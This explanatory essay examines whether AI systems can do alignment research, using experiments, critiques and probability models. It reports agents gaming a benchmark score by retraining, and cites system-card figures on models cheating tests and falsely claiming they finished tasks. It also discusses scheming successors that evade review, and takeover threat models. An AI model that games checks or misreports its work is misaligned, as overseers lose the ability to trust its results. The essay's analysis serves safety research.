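Even the tests people do think of may be too coarse. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but with its sample sizes, only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points counted as clear. The ability to follow precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The test rules out a collapse, as the team says, but it can miss smaller losses that are still real.

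In most of these experiments, a strong AI improved a much weaker one, but the plan requires an AI to align a successor more capable than itself. So the team had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable according to Epoch's index. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

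This result is encouraging for the plan, but it should be given less weight for three reasons. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so Sonnet did not start from nothing. Sonnet was also trying to raise this particular audit score, which may make its model look better than it would on another test. Finally, the two systems were only two points apart on Epoch's index.

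The team found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by retraining the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. Earlier in 2026, Wen and others had also had agents work on human-designed alignment scores, and Chen and colleagues cite that work as further evidence that such agents are prone to cheating. An agent more strongly driven to raise its score might cheat in ways that are harder to notice.

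The team limits its claims to failures that people can already measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. Other failures may show up only after an AI has worked on something for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback comes quickly. The team also did not test whether its improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

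### Convincing results that are wrong

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI tried to sabotage it. They worry that a safety assessment could look sound and survive review but be wrong, leading the developer to confidently deploy a dangerous system. They worry less that people and AI systems will fail to find a way to align the next system, because those involved would know they had failed and could stop.

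Such an assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can supervise a fuzzy task if their judgement is reliable. For example, it is hard to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one reliably, so they can train an AI to do so. When experts decide what a laboratory experiment reveals about a future AI's behaviour, however, they can all be wrong in the same direction.

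Alignment research cannot avoid such decisions. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to measure something else, such as how honestly the AI answers test questions, and then judge how well that predicts what the AI will do in the world. They also have to choose which lines of research to pursue and combine the results into one estimate.

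Other sciences have recovered from long periods of bad judgement. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on such corrections, because researchers might discover their mistake only when a misaligned AI is released.

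Human alignment researchers make these mistakes too, so the case against the plan also depends on the claim that AI systems' mistakes will be harder to find. The paper's main reason for this claim is that developers train AI on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

An invented example shows how misleading it could be to judge AI research by the errors reviewers find. Suppose a batch of AI papers contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 78 errors and miss 22. Training on their approval then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. In the next batch, the reviewers find about 10 errors and miss about 18. The work looks about eight times as reliable, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only a sixth.

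AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers would not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that shows the model it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. The model might also pick up clues much subtler than a file name. More capable systems might base their arguments on concepts that people cannot follow. The amount of AI work to review is also a problem, because reviewers with too much to read tend to check less, as they did at the software company He and colleagues studied.

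Once agents also design the measures, a flaw in a measure would affect every project that uses it. This did not happen in the experiments by Chen and colleagues because people chose and inspected the benchmarks. They argue that their kind of research is fairly safe to automate because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works. That is true of the training methods, but people still had to use their judgement to choose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark runs show how much depended on that choice.

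Today's systems already present poor work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because the tasks left no honest way to succeed. People can also still catch many such errors fairly easily. But some alignment problems may also be impossible for a given system, and reviewers would not know which ones, so they could not easily tell a false claim of success from a true one.

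The paper gives reasons to expect hidden errors but does not measure how common they are, and using AI systems as researchers has some advantages that could offset the problem. Developers can have a system repeat the same project many times, or plant known errors in its papers and count how many the reviewers catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that uses planted errors, which would help with the kinds of mistakes that somebody can think of planting.

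### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system writing ten papers, each with evidence that the system's successor is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, a flaw in that theory could make them all misleading.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a hypothetical case. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports a reassuring result, which is twice as likely if the successor is not scheming.

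1. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely if the successor is not scheming. The probability that it is scheming falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.
2. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming successor would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one.
3. The ten results are then 0.9/1,024 + 0.1, or about 0.101, times as likely from a scheming successor as from an honest one.
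4. The probability of scheming is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%.

A developer who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90. More papers of the same kind would hardly change the risk.

| Evidence | Probability that the successor is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that share the assumption | 9.2% |
| A hundred papers that share it | 9.1% |
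| Ten papers that share it and one that does not | 4.8% |

Ninety more papers that rely on the theory lower the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, while a single paper that does not need the theory nearly halves it. AI labour makes the ninety papers easy to write. Its value for alignment therefore depends on whether it can produce evidence that would fail for different reasons, but copies of one system share the same training and blind spots.

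A developer who knew about the shared theory could allow for it, as the calculation does. Some connections are easy to see, such as two papers that use the same technique to look inside a model. Others may stay hidden, as when three groups of papers depend on each other even though no two of them do. Connections can also appear suddenly, for example if a new system gains an ability that many earlier papers had assumed it lacked.

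The developer could have an AI pick out the few papers that matter most. That would leave fewer connections to work out, but the developer would have to trust the AI's choice of papers, which is also hard to check.

### Two possible remedies

People could train AI systems to do hard-to-supervise tasks well if they could reward correct answers, but human approval does not show that an answer to such a task is correct. Bowkis and colleagues identify two possible solutions and find serious gaps in both.

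One approach is generalisation, which means training an AI on a related task that people can grade and relying on the skill to carry over. Suppose developers want an AI that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check those predictions. To do this well, it might have to learn what makes models honest or dishonest.

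The AI might also learn only how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, it will learn their errors. Developers also cannot check directly whether the skill has carried over to other experiments, because they do not know how to grade those experiments. AI's success at writing is weak evidence that the skill will carry over, since people judge writing fairly well and can train AI on it directly.

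Carlsmith is more hopeful about studying how skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones. Researchers who can grade problems at two levels of difficulty could train an AI on the easier level and test it on the harder one. If it does well across many subjects, they have some reason to trust it on problems one level harder than they can grade. He compares this to judging a string theory textbook by its authors' reputation and the review it went through, instead of by its equations. This reasoning fails if an AI deliberately behaves differently when people can check its work, so it depends on detecting scheming by other means.

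The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In one version, people break a hard question into easier ones and check the answers to those. In another, two AI systems debate and a person decides a single point that the dispute depends on.

Some of the easier questions will still require judgement. For instance, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. Breaking up the question still helps if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often they do in alignment research. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however finely it was divided and however well two AI systems debated it. He thinks the prospects are better for research at the level of the best human experts, which is all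 the plan needs at first.

The existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers. A logical argument's conclusion holds if every step does, but the answers in a safety assessment are probabilities and may share assumptions, as in the case of the ten papers. Treating them as independent would repeat the error the method was supposed to prevent.

Researchers can study both remedies before AI can do alignment research by itself. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that a specialist can judge but a novice cannot, and testing which kinds of AI assistance lead the novice to the specialist's verdict. They also suggest having AI systems continue real research projects that finished after the systems' training data ended, so that researchers know the outcome but the systems don't. These studies have an earlier deadline than most alignment research, because people need a way to judge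 safety assessments before they rely on the first one written by AI. The search for a better training method against sycophancy, for example, can wait for agents that try 150 methods in two days.

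## Is leaving alignment to AI an excuse for neglecting the hard problems?

Some critics argue that the plan to have AI do most alignment research will fail. Some also argue that people favour it for a bad reason, because it lets them avoid the hardest problems or lets AI companies keep building in the meantime. These two criticisms need different evidence, because people's motives for favouring a plan don't determine whether it will work.

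### Help that is already dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the harshest argument that such plans will fail. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Yudkowsky would have settled for a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. Researchers normally find such ideas by failing many times, but he expected the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone.

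He argued that weaker AI offers no way out:

1. A weak AI may be safe, but another developer will soon build a stronger one.
2. Someone therefore has to use AI to stop every other developer from building a dangerous system. To indicate how much power this would take, Yudkowsky gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics processors, which he did not recommend.
3. People cannot do anything like that today, so the AI would have to work out how, using facts about the world that they do not know.
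4. Without those facts, people cannot check the plan by predicting its results.
5. An AI that could make such a plan could also kill everyone, so people would have to align it before they could safely use it.

This argument works best against an AI that acts in the world. Someone who reads an AI's proposal for a new training method can try it on a small model first, so she doesn't have to foresee everything that might follow. Yudkowsky thought people with his textbook could apply a century of good ideas in six months, which even suggests that such ideas are much easier to use than to find. But those people would know that the textbook was right, whereas an AI's proposal might be wrong or deceptive. Yudkowsky also expected many of the problems of superintelligence not to show up in weaker systems at all. He reasoned that if deliberate deception appears about as early as the average problem,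 around half of the problems will first appear after AI systems have begun to deceive.

AI that is too weak to take over the world has already given some useful help with alignment. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour. That counts against any claim that all AI help with alignment is dangerous, but people could already measure those ten failures. A commenter called aysja wrote under a 2023 essay by John Wentworth that plans to leave the harder problems to AI need an AI clever enough to solve new scientific problems but not clever enough to deceive people successfully. Aysja was not sure that any AI would fall within that range.

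Even if the range exists, AI may pass through it quickly. Suppose the longest tasks an AI can manage are eight times as long at the top of the range as at the bottom. If that length doubles every four months, as several groups estimate, developers would have a year to use the help before their newest systems left the range. After that, they could keep using the older systems, but less cautious competitors might use newer ones.

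### Plans that assume the hard part away

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) complained that most of the field was not working on a problem he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will suddenly begin to carry over to many new kinds of task while its alignment will not. He went through about a dozen approaches and asked whether each would help with this problem if it succeeded. He wrote most of the discussion as imaginary conversations with the researchers concerned, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them.

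One of these approaches resembles the plan to leave alignment to AI. If developers could train an AI to be truthful, they could ask it whether it was plotting to deceive them and, if so, how to fix that. Soares answered that nobody knows how to keep an AI truthful through the sharp left turn. Anyone who could would already have made an enormous advance on the problem the truthful AI was supposed to help with.

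The same objection applies to an automated alignment researcher only if the sharp left turn comes before AI is good enough to do the research. Carlsmith hopes that a system at the level of the best human researchers will be easier to align than a superintelligence. Such a system could help people prepare for a later turn, but if the turn comes at or below that level, they will face the hard problem without help. Soares acknowledged that some of his colleagues did not believe in the turn at all, and nobody can measure how far off it is.

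In *A central AI alignment problem*, he attributed his pessimism to how few people were working on the problem, and he summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed". He did not think the problem was exceptionally difficult, and he called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic for that reason. A hundred fairly independent projects with two hundred people would have given him some hope, even if he doubted every one of them. If each project independently had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 10% with five projects and about 87% with a hundred.

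Soares was glad that some people were looking for ways around the problem, but he objected to nearly everyone in the field doing so. He compared this to preparing for a pandemic mainly by encouraging people to eat healthily.

### Hiring an expert without knowing the subject

Wentworth's essay *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI would be in the client's position, since they would not know what they needed, what to ask for or what was possible, and that a better expert would not help them much.

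In Wentworth's example of what could go wrong, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that it is not trying to deceive them and decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that a prediction about text is not evidence that the action is a good idea. Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this mistake, but he thought real mistakes would be subtler, and trial and error does not help people who cannot tell that anything has gone wrong.

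Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this would rule out most office work. Tim Cook, then head of Apple, could not have designed an iPhone, yet Apple made them, because checking work is often much easier than doing it. Wentworth replied that when outsourcing succeeds, the buyer could usually have done any single piece of the work or is buying something fairly standard. He gave the example of his uncle, who runs a septic business and had paid for a customer-tracking app that turned out badly. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, pointed out that people can tell an app is slow without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle had no way to pick out a competent developer in advance and could not afford to keep paying for apps until he found one.

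A third commenter suggested that a buyer needs no expertise if the result is easy to see. President Kennedy would not have needed to know how to build a rocket to offer a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon, since anyone could see whether they landed and came home. But the commenter accepted that alignment has no such test yet. Paulson's reply therefore works for the parts of alignment research with testable results, which are the parts that critics worry about least.

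The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended the reply more broadly in a later review of the essay. She argued that if recognising a good solution were no easier than finding one, someone who had solved alignment would be unable to convince most of the people who mattered, and she did not think that was the case. She still worried that developers might train an AI to explain its work clearly on other subjects but be unable to test whether its explanations were as good on alignment, and that a reckless company might consult its AI without due care. She thought outsourcing could be of some use to a company that went one step at a time and had strong safeguards, some of which nobody yet knows how to build.

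Reviewers have to reject bad solutions as well as recognise good ones. Suppose an AI produces 100 proposals, of which five would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They accept about 14 proposals, and only about a third of those would work. If they learn enough to accept just 1% of the bad ones, more than four fifths of the accepted proposals would work. This supports Wentworth's advice that people who hope to outsource alignment should first study its hardest parts themselves. He expected even partial understanding to help.

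Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that if people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea, they will also fail without AI. This is a fair reply to people who think human researchers should do all the work, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's advice. Wentworth replied that people who want to outsource the problem are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, and so have not tried to understand it very deeply.

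### Solving the problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai argued that good alignment research can make things worse. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI until the problem seems solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they may release the AI anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, yet he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic, and the idea came to him as he tried to work out why.

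Several commenters doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they understood. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler".

To illustrate, suppose that a company releasing an AI with a visible problem unsolved runs a 10% risk of catastrophe from that problem and a separate 20% risk from a hidden one. If the company waits until someone solves the visible problem, researchers will have time to halve the hidden risk.

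| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Researchers solve the visible problem quickly, and the company releases the AI | 20% |
| They solve it slowly, and the company waits | 10% |
| They solve it slowly, and the company releases the AI anyway | 28% |

Solving the visible problem quickly is safer if the chance that the company would wait is below about 44%, and more dangerous if it is higher. Dai's argument therefore fails for companies that would release their systems regardless. But this does little to help the case for automated alignment research, because that plan also relies on the developer stopping when a safety assessment gives a bad result.

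Dai himself mentions alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counter-argument that people may have to solve some visible problems before they can work on less visible ones. For example, learning to align today's models could teach researchers what they need to know to align much stronger ones. Dai would ask whether even more obscure problems deserve the effort more.

Dai's worry becomes more serious if AI speeds up work on visible problems, like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments, much more than work on hidden ones. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he lists one hidden problem with the plan to leave alignment to AI, that AI systems need to be competent at philosophy to help with safety research. He thinks making leaders understand such a problem is almost as good as solving it.

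### Faster alignment research and faster everything else

Automating AI research could also speed up the work of making AI more capable, and that work may be easier to automate. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay argued that companies can ultimately measure capability by revenue and try again after a failure, while people have to evaluate alignment with their own fallible judgement, and a failure may be permanent. If this difference is inherent to the two tasks, work on automating alignment research will not remove it. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible.

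*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment, unlike coding, may also lack tasks on which an AI can safely learn from results.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research on seven factors that affect how much AI could speed them up. A commenter under the post expected one of these factors, task length, to slow capabilities research more than alignment research. The commenter argued that once AI systems do well at tasks that take hours but fail at those that take months, developers will need very long tests to improve them, while much alignment research can still use short ones. The half-hour training runs in Chen and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. However, alignment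 research loses this advantage when it studies failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days.

An earlier critique, *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, doubted that an AI assistant would help safety research more than the rest of OpenAI's work, though it granted that the assistant could still do more good than harm. Whether safety research gets more help matters because speeding up both equally does not change which finishes first. If a dangerous AI is five years of research away at today's pace and the alignment work it requires would take ten, doubling the speed of both would still leave the alignment work unfinished when the AI arrives.

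| Speed-up of capabilities research | Speed-up of alignment research | Dangerous AI arrives after | Alignment work is done after | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10 times | 5 times | 6 months | 2 years | 18 months |
| 10 times | 20 times | 6 months | 6 months | None |

Unless AI speeds up alignment research at least twice as much as capabilities research, someone still has to hold back the dangerous system. But even help that falls short of that ratio can make the necessary delay much shorter. A developer that would never agree to wait five years might agree to wait 18 months. This is a reason to want both AI help and a way to slow down, as Carlsmith does.

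### What people could do without AI

The critics themselves say that progress on the hard problems has been slow. Soares estimated that, at the pace of the previous decade, the theoretical work he favoured would take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI. He estimated that three to six people were doing this work, and hoped for fifty. Even if having ten times as many people made the work go ten times as fast, it would take ten years, and Vaintrob and her co-authors expect AI to become a large help with strategy in half that time. Soares thought early breakthroughs might shorten the century, but nobody can count on them.

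If time is short, people may have to choose between relying on AI help and delaying dangerous AI, but a lack of time does not make the help reliable. Delay is not a complete answer either, because somebody would still have to use the extra time to solve the problem. Yudkowsky thought that if the largest developers all held back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

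Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a rule of thumb in his reply to Wentworth, which was that if today's alignment researchers would succeed given much more time, they are also reasonably likely to succeed given many AI systems of roughly human ability. He allowed for exceptions, since the work might come to require skills that today's researchers lack or might not divide well among many workers. Soares would reject the premise, because he thought most of the field was heading in the wrong direction, and more time or more workers would take it further that way. Both views give people a reason to work on the hard problems now, so that AI systems will have useful research to speed up.

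### How to recognise an excuse

Soares called the people whose plans he criticised virtuous and did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Yudkowsky questioned people's motives, writing that almost everyone in AI safety picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. James Payor, another commenter under Wentworth's essay, claimed without naming anyone or giving evidence that people with no good ideas for solving alignment themselves were using the plan to justify speeding up dangerous technology.

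At least some of the neglect these critics describe predates the plan. Soares wrote his complaint a year before OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) repeated an estimate of about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. The three to six people Soares counted would be 1 or 2% of them, although he was counting only one kind of work on the hard problems. If researchers avoided those problems before anyone proposed leaving them to AI, the wish to publish may explain more of the neglect than the plan does.

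Spending little effort on the hard problems is also weaker evidence of excuse-making than it looks, because someone who sincerely expects AI to do this work with far less effort in a few years would also spend little on it now. The sincere person should prepare differently, though, because they will need to judge the AI's answers and so have a reason to study the hard problems and test methods of review. Karnofsky, for example, wanted people to do alignment research now partly, and perhaps mostly, so that they could automate it better later. Wentworth, who made the accusation, called Karnofsky a good role model, so he did not think it applied to everyone.

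A company that plans to hand alignment research to AI should be able to say when it would not do so. A useful condition would specify the evidence the company requires, the risk it would accept and who outside the company gets to check. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it could meet that target without knowing whether to trust the system with alignment. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but that figure does not show how much of the work was on alignment or how well people could judge it.

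The most revealing evidence would be how a company responds if AI help disappoints. Suppose its agents keep improving test scores for two years but make no headway on the problems that have no test. A company that had relied on them in good faith would have to delay its next system or put many more people on those problems. If the company instead released the system on schedule and said the next generation of agents would catch up, Payor's accusation would be much easier to believe.

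## How sure must one be that the help will come?

Deferring a question is risky because the AI help may come too late, be poor at that kind of question, or never reach the people who need it. In a comment under *Which questions can't we punt?*, Ord accepted that the essay's argument would work if researchers knew for certain which topics would get more than a hundred times today's effort before anyone needed the results. He then worked out what happens if they are uncertain about this.

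### A weight instead of a filter

Ord simplified the uncertainty to two outcomes. With probability p, later AI work on a question exceeds present work more than a hundredfold and comes in time, which leaves present work with less than 1% of its value. Otherwise nobody does any appreciable extra work, and present work keeps its full value. On average, its value is multiplied by

(1 − p) + p × (less than 0.01)

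If p is the probability that the help will come, working on the question now is worth about 1 − p times what it would be worth with no chance of help, unless p is very near 1. An even chance of help halves that value, and a 90% chance cuts it to about a tenth.

Those are large reductions, but topics also differ greatly in value. Ord thought it not that rare for a person's best topic of one kind to be more than twice as good as her best topic of another kind. In those cases, halving the value of the better topic would not change her choice.

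For illustration, suppose that, ignoring AI help, the best late-stage topic is worth between a third and three times as much as the best early-stage one for two thirds of researchers. Suppose also that these ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on equal value. If no help were coming, half of researchers should choose the late-stage topic. With a 50% chance of help, about a quarter still should, and with a 90% chance, about 2%.

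Vaintrob and her co-authors would normally take up a late-stage question only if it is timely. Under Ord's model, such a question can be worth working on now just because it is valuable enough, even if help will probably come first.

### Dividing a field's effort

The same model shows how a whole field could divide its work. Ord assumed that research has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the work on a question adds the same benefit. Let w be a question's importance and x the researcher-years spent on it.

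1. If help comes, present work hardly matters, so the expected benefit of the work is about w·(1 − p)·ln(x).
2. One more researcher-year adds w·(1 − p)/x.
3. If this figure is higher for one question than for another, the field can gain by moving a year of work to it. The best division makes the figure equal for all questions.
4. Each question should therefore get work in proportion to w·(1 − p).

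Suppose a field has 100 researcher-years to divide between two equally important questions. One will certainly get no AI help in time, and the table shows the chance that the other will get help.

| Chance of help with the late question | Years for the question that gets no help | Years for the late question |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 67 | 33 |
| 90% | 91 | 9 |
| 95% | 95 | 5 |

If the late question were ten times as important, the two questions would get equal shares of the work even at 90% confidence that the help will come. Ord concluded that late-stage topics should get more work than the quick first pass the essay allows for.

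These shares include work people have already done. If there is a 90% chance that the help will come, and people have already put 30 researcher-years into the late question and none into the other, then the late question's share of the total of 130 years is only 12. It has already received more than that, so all 100 new years should go to the other question.

Logarithmic returns are a reasonable assumption when nobody knows how hard a problem is. In a series of posts on research priorities, Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefits of working on such a problem often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it. If a problem might need anywhere from one researcher-year to a thousand, increasing the work from 10 researcher-years to 20 is about as likely to solve it as increasing it from 100 to 200.

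The assumption fails when people know roughly how much work a question needs. If a useful survey takes 20 researcher-years, spending nine on it may produce nothing, so the field should do the whole survey or none of it. The formula also makes the first few hours on any question enormously valuable. It therefore assigns some work to every question unless help is certain, even though a field with thousands of possible questions has to leave some out.

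### When the help is only partial

Ord assumed that later help would be either overwhelming or absent. He recognised that this assumption might affect the result, and he was not sure how best to relax it. One way is to consider several amounts of later work. Suppose returns are logarithmic, people do x researcher-years of work now, and later researchers do the equivalent of a researcher-years. One more year of work now is then worth 1/(x + a). Its expected value is the average of 1/(x + a) over the possible values of a, weighted by their probabilities.

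Suppose people have done ten researcher-years on a question and expect the following.

| Later work (researcher-years) | Probability | Value one more year now would keep | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 90 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 990 | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |

Another year of research now keeps about 23% of its full value. About 85% of that comes from cases in which later researchers do no more than people have already done, though these cases are only 30% likely. In the all-or-nothing model, a 90% chance of help would leave about 11% of the full value.

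Averaging the amounts of later work before working out the value of present work would give a badly wrong answer. The average here is 425 researcher-years, which would suggest that a year of present work keeps only about 2% of its value. Most of that average comes from the 40% chance that the help is very large, when present work hardly matters.

If the field again had 100 researcher-years to divide between the question in the table and an equally important one that would get no later work, the first should get about 24 of them instead of nine. But partial help can also favour deferral. If the worst 10% of cases brought ten later researcher-years instead of none, and the rest all brought 990, one more year now would keep only about 6% of its value.

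In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) had used the same reasoning to compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was about 0.22 times as likely as the late one and that present work was about 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario. They also expected the late scenario to get ten times as much work in total, because people would have longer to do it. Multiplying the three figures makes work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the late one.

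The result depends heavily on the last estimate, which ranged from 1.4 to 30, giving a ratio between about 0.5 and 10. In a second model, where present work attracts future work, the late scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as the early one. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario was better by several orders of magnitude, and that an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical one in the other. Ord made a similar argument eleven years later, in reply to an essay that Cotton-Barratt had helped write.

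### Can anyone be more than 90% sure?

Raising the chance of help from 50% to 55% reduces the value of present work by only a tenth, but raising it from 90% to 95% halves it. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone can reasonably be more than 90% sure. Ord thought this possible for some questions but not for many, because several things could go wrong:

- Researchers outside the AI companies may not have access to the tools. An intelligence explosion could take place inside a company that does not use its AI for this kind of work.
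- People may need the analysis sooner than they expect, for instance because ideas take time to spread.
- AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual and philosophical work.

If these three obstacles are independent, each must have less than about a 3.5% chance of occurring for the help to be more than 90% likely to come. That standard is hard to meet because Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 already restrict access, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were much better at engineering than at research judgement.

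Cotton-Barratt replied that a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many areas, but that some things people want to do would still be far harder than others. He thought it could be more than 90% safe to expect people to do something useful once it had become very easy, though he did not assume they would do it as soon as it became possible. He compared this to someone before the industrial revolution predicting that people would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

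That prediction would have been right, but greater capacity does not guarantee a complete answer. Governments agreed on the Outer Space Treaty two years before the first Moon landing, yet they are still working out how it applies to space resources.

Cotton-Barratt also expected strong demand for AI tools that improve strategic understanding. He thought they were obvious things to build, and expected work on them to be under way in some form before the most radical effects of AI. He was willing to assume by default that help would come in time, and to commit part, though not all, of a research portfolio to that assumption. But demand for these tools does not ensure that they will work on the hardest questions. Forethought's *Design sketches*, a proposal for such tools, acknowledges that on some of the most important questions, past frequencies help least and new reasoning matters most.

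The two positions are closer than they look, because the chance that help arrives in time depends on when people need the answer. Vaintrob and her co-authors guess that the help is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. If there is an 80% chance that it arrives within that range, and the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the help has about a 78% chance of arriving within ten years and a 94% chance of arriving within twenty. On timing alone, the chance of help for a question with a fixed deadline ten years away is therefore well short of 90%.

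Many late-stage questions have no fixed deadline. People will have to decide how to divide distant galaxies only once they can send probes there, which probably requires very advanced AI. If AI progress is slow, both the help and the decision will come later. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. If he is right, early help is less likely, but many of the decisions that need it will also come later.

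For such questions, whether help arrives before the decision matters more than the date it arrives. Someone could reasonably be more than 90% sure that people will have good advice before they divide the galaxies, because so much has to happen first. It is harder to be that sure about the first laws for superintelligent agents. Lawmakers may have to write them soon after such agents appear, when AI may still be much better at engineering than at law.

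### Planning for the worlds where the help fails

Cotton-Barratt also objected that reducing a question's value by a percentage can hide what the remaining work is for. If present work matters mainly when AI help doesn't come, researchers should design it for that situation and ask how much influence they would have in it.

The right research design depends on why the AI help fails. If outside researchers have no access to the tools, a paper may need to persuade the people inside an AI company who do. If AI is good at engineering but poor at philosophy, everyone may have to rely on the best human analysis. If the decision comes early, a short set of recommendations will be more useful than a long, unfinished programme of theory.

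Ord agreed that planning for these situations was technically correct. He thought it fairly easy within a project, since a researcher can imagine that no advanced AI advice arrives in time. It is harder when choosing among projects.

Logarithmic returns already account for present work counting more when nobody adds to it, but not for whether anyone can act on it. If there is an 80% chance of help, present work keeps about 20% of its value. It keeps about 60% if it would have three times its usual influence in cases where help doesn't come, because frightened governments are looking for any plan at all. It keeps about 7% if it would have a third of its usual influence in those cases, because one company makes the decision in secret.

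Cotton-Barratt expected a world without timely help to be significantly worse, but he was unsure whether people today would have more or less influence over it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough and tentative research note, gives some reason to think that this depends on the research question. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, people would have little time to use human-level AI labour before superintelligence. In the later scenarios, progress after automation would probably be slower, so they would have longer to use it. The help therefore seems most likely to fail if AI develops very soon.

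The note estimates that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most influence if that automation is two to ten years away, and that direct work is best suited to the shorter end of that range. Efforts to improve a future in which AI does not take over probably have the most influence if the automation is more than ten years away. Work on space governance is mostly of this second kind. If the estimates are right, it would have less influence in the fast scenarios where AI help is most likely to fail, so Ord's formula would give it too much weight. Research on preventing a takeover could have more influence in those scenarios, in which case the formula would give it too little.

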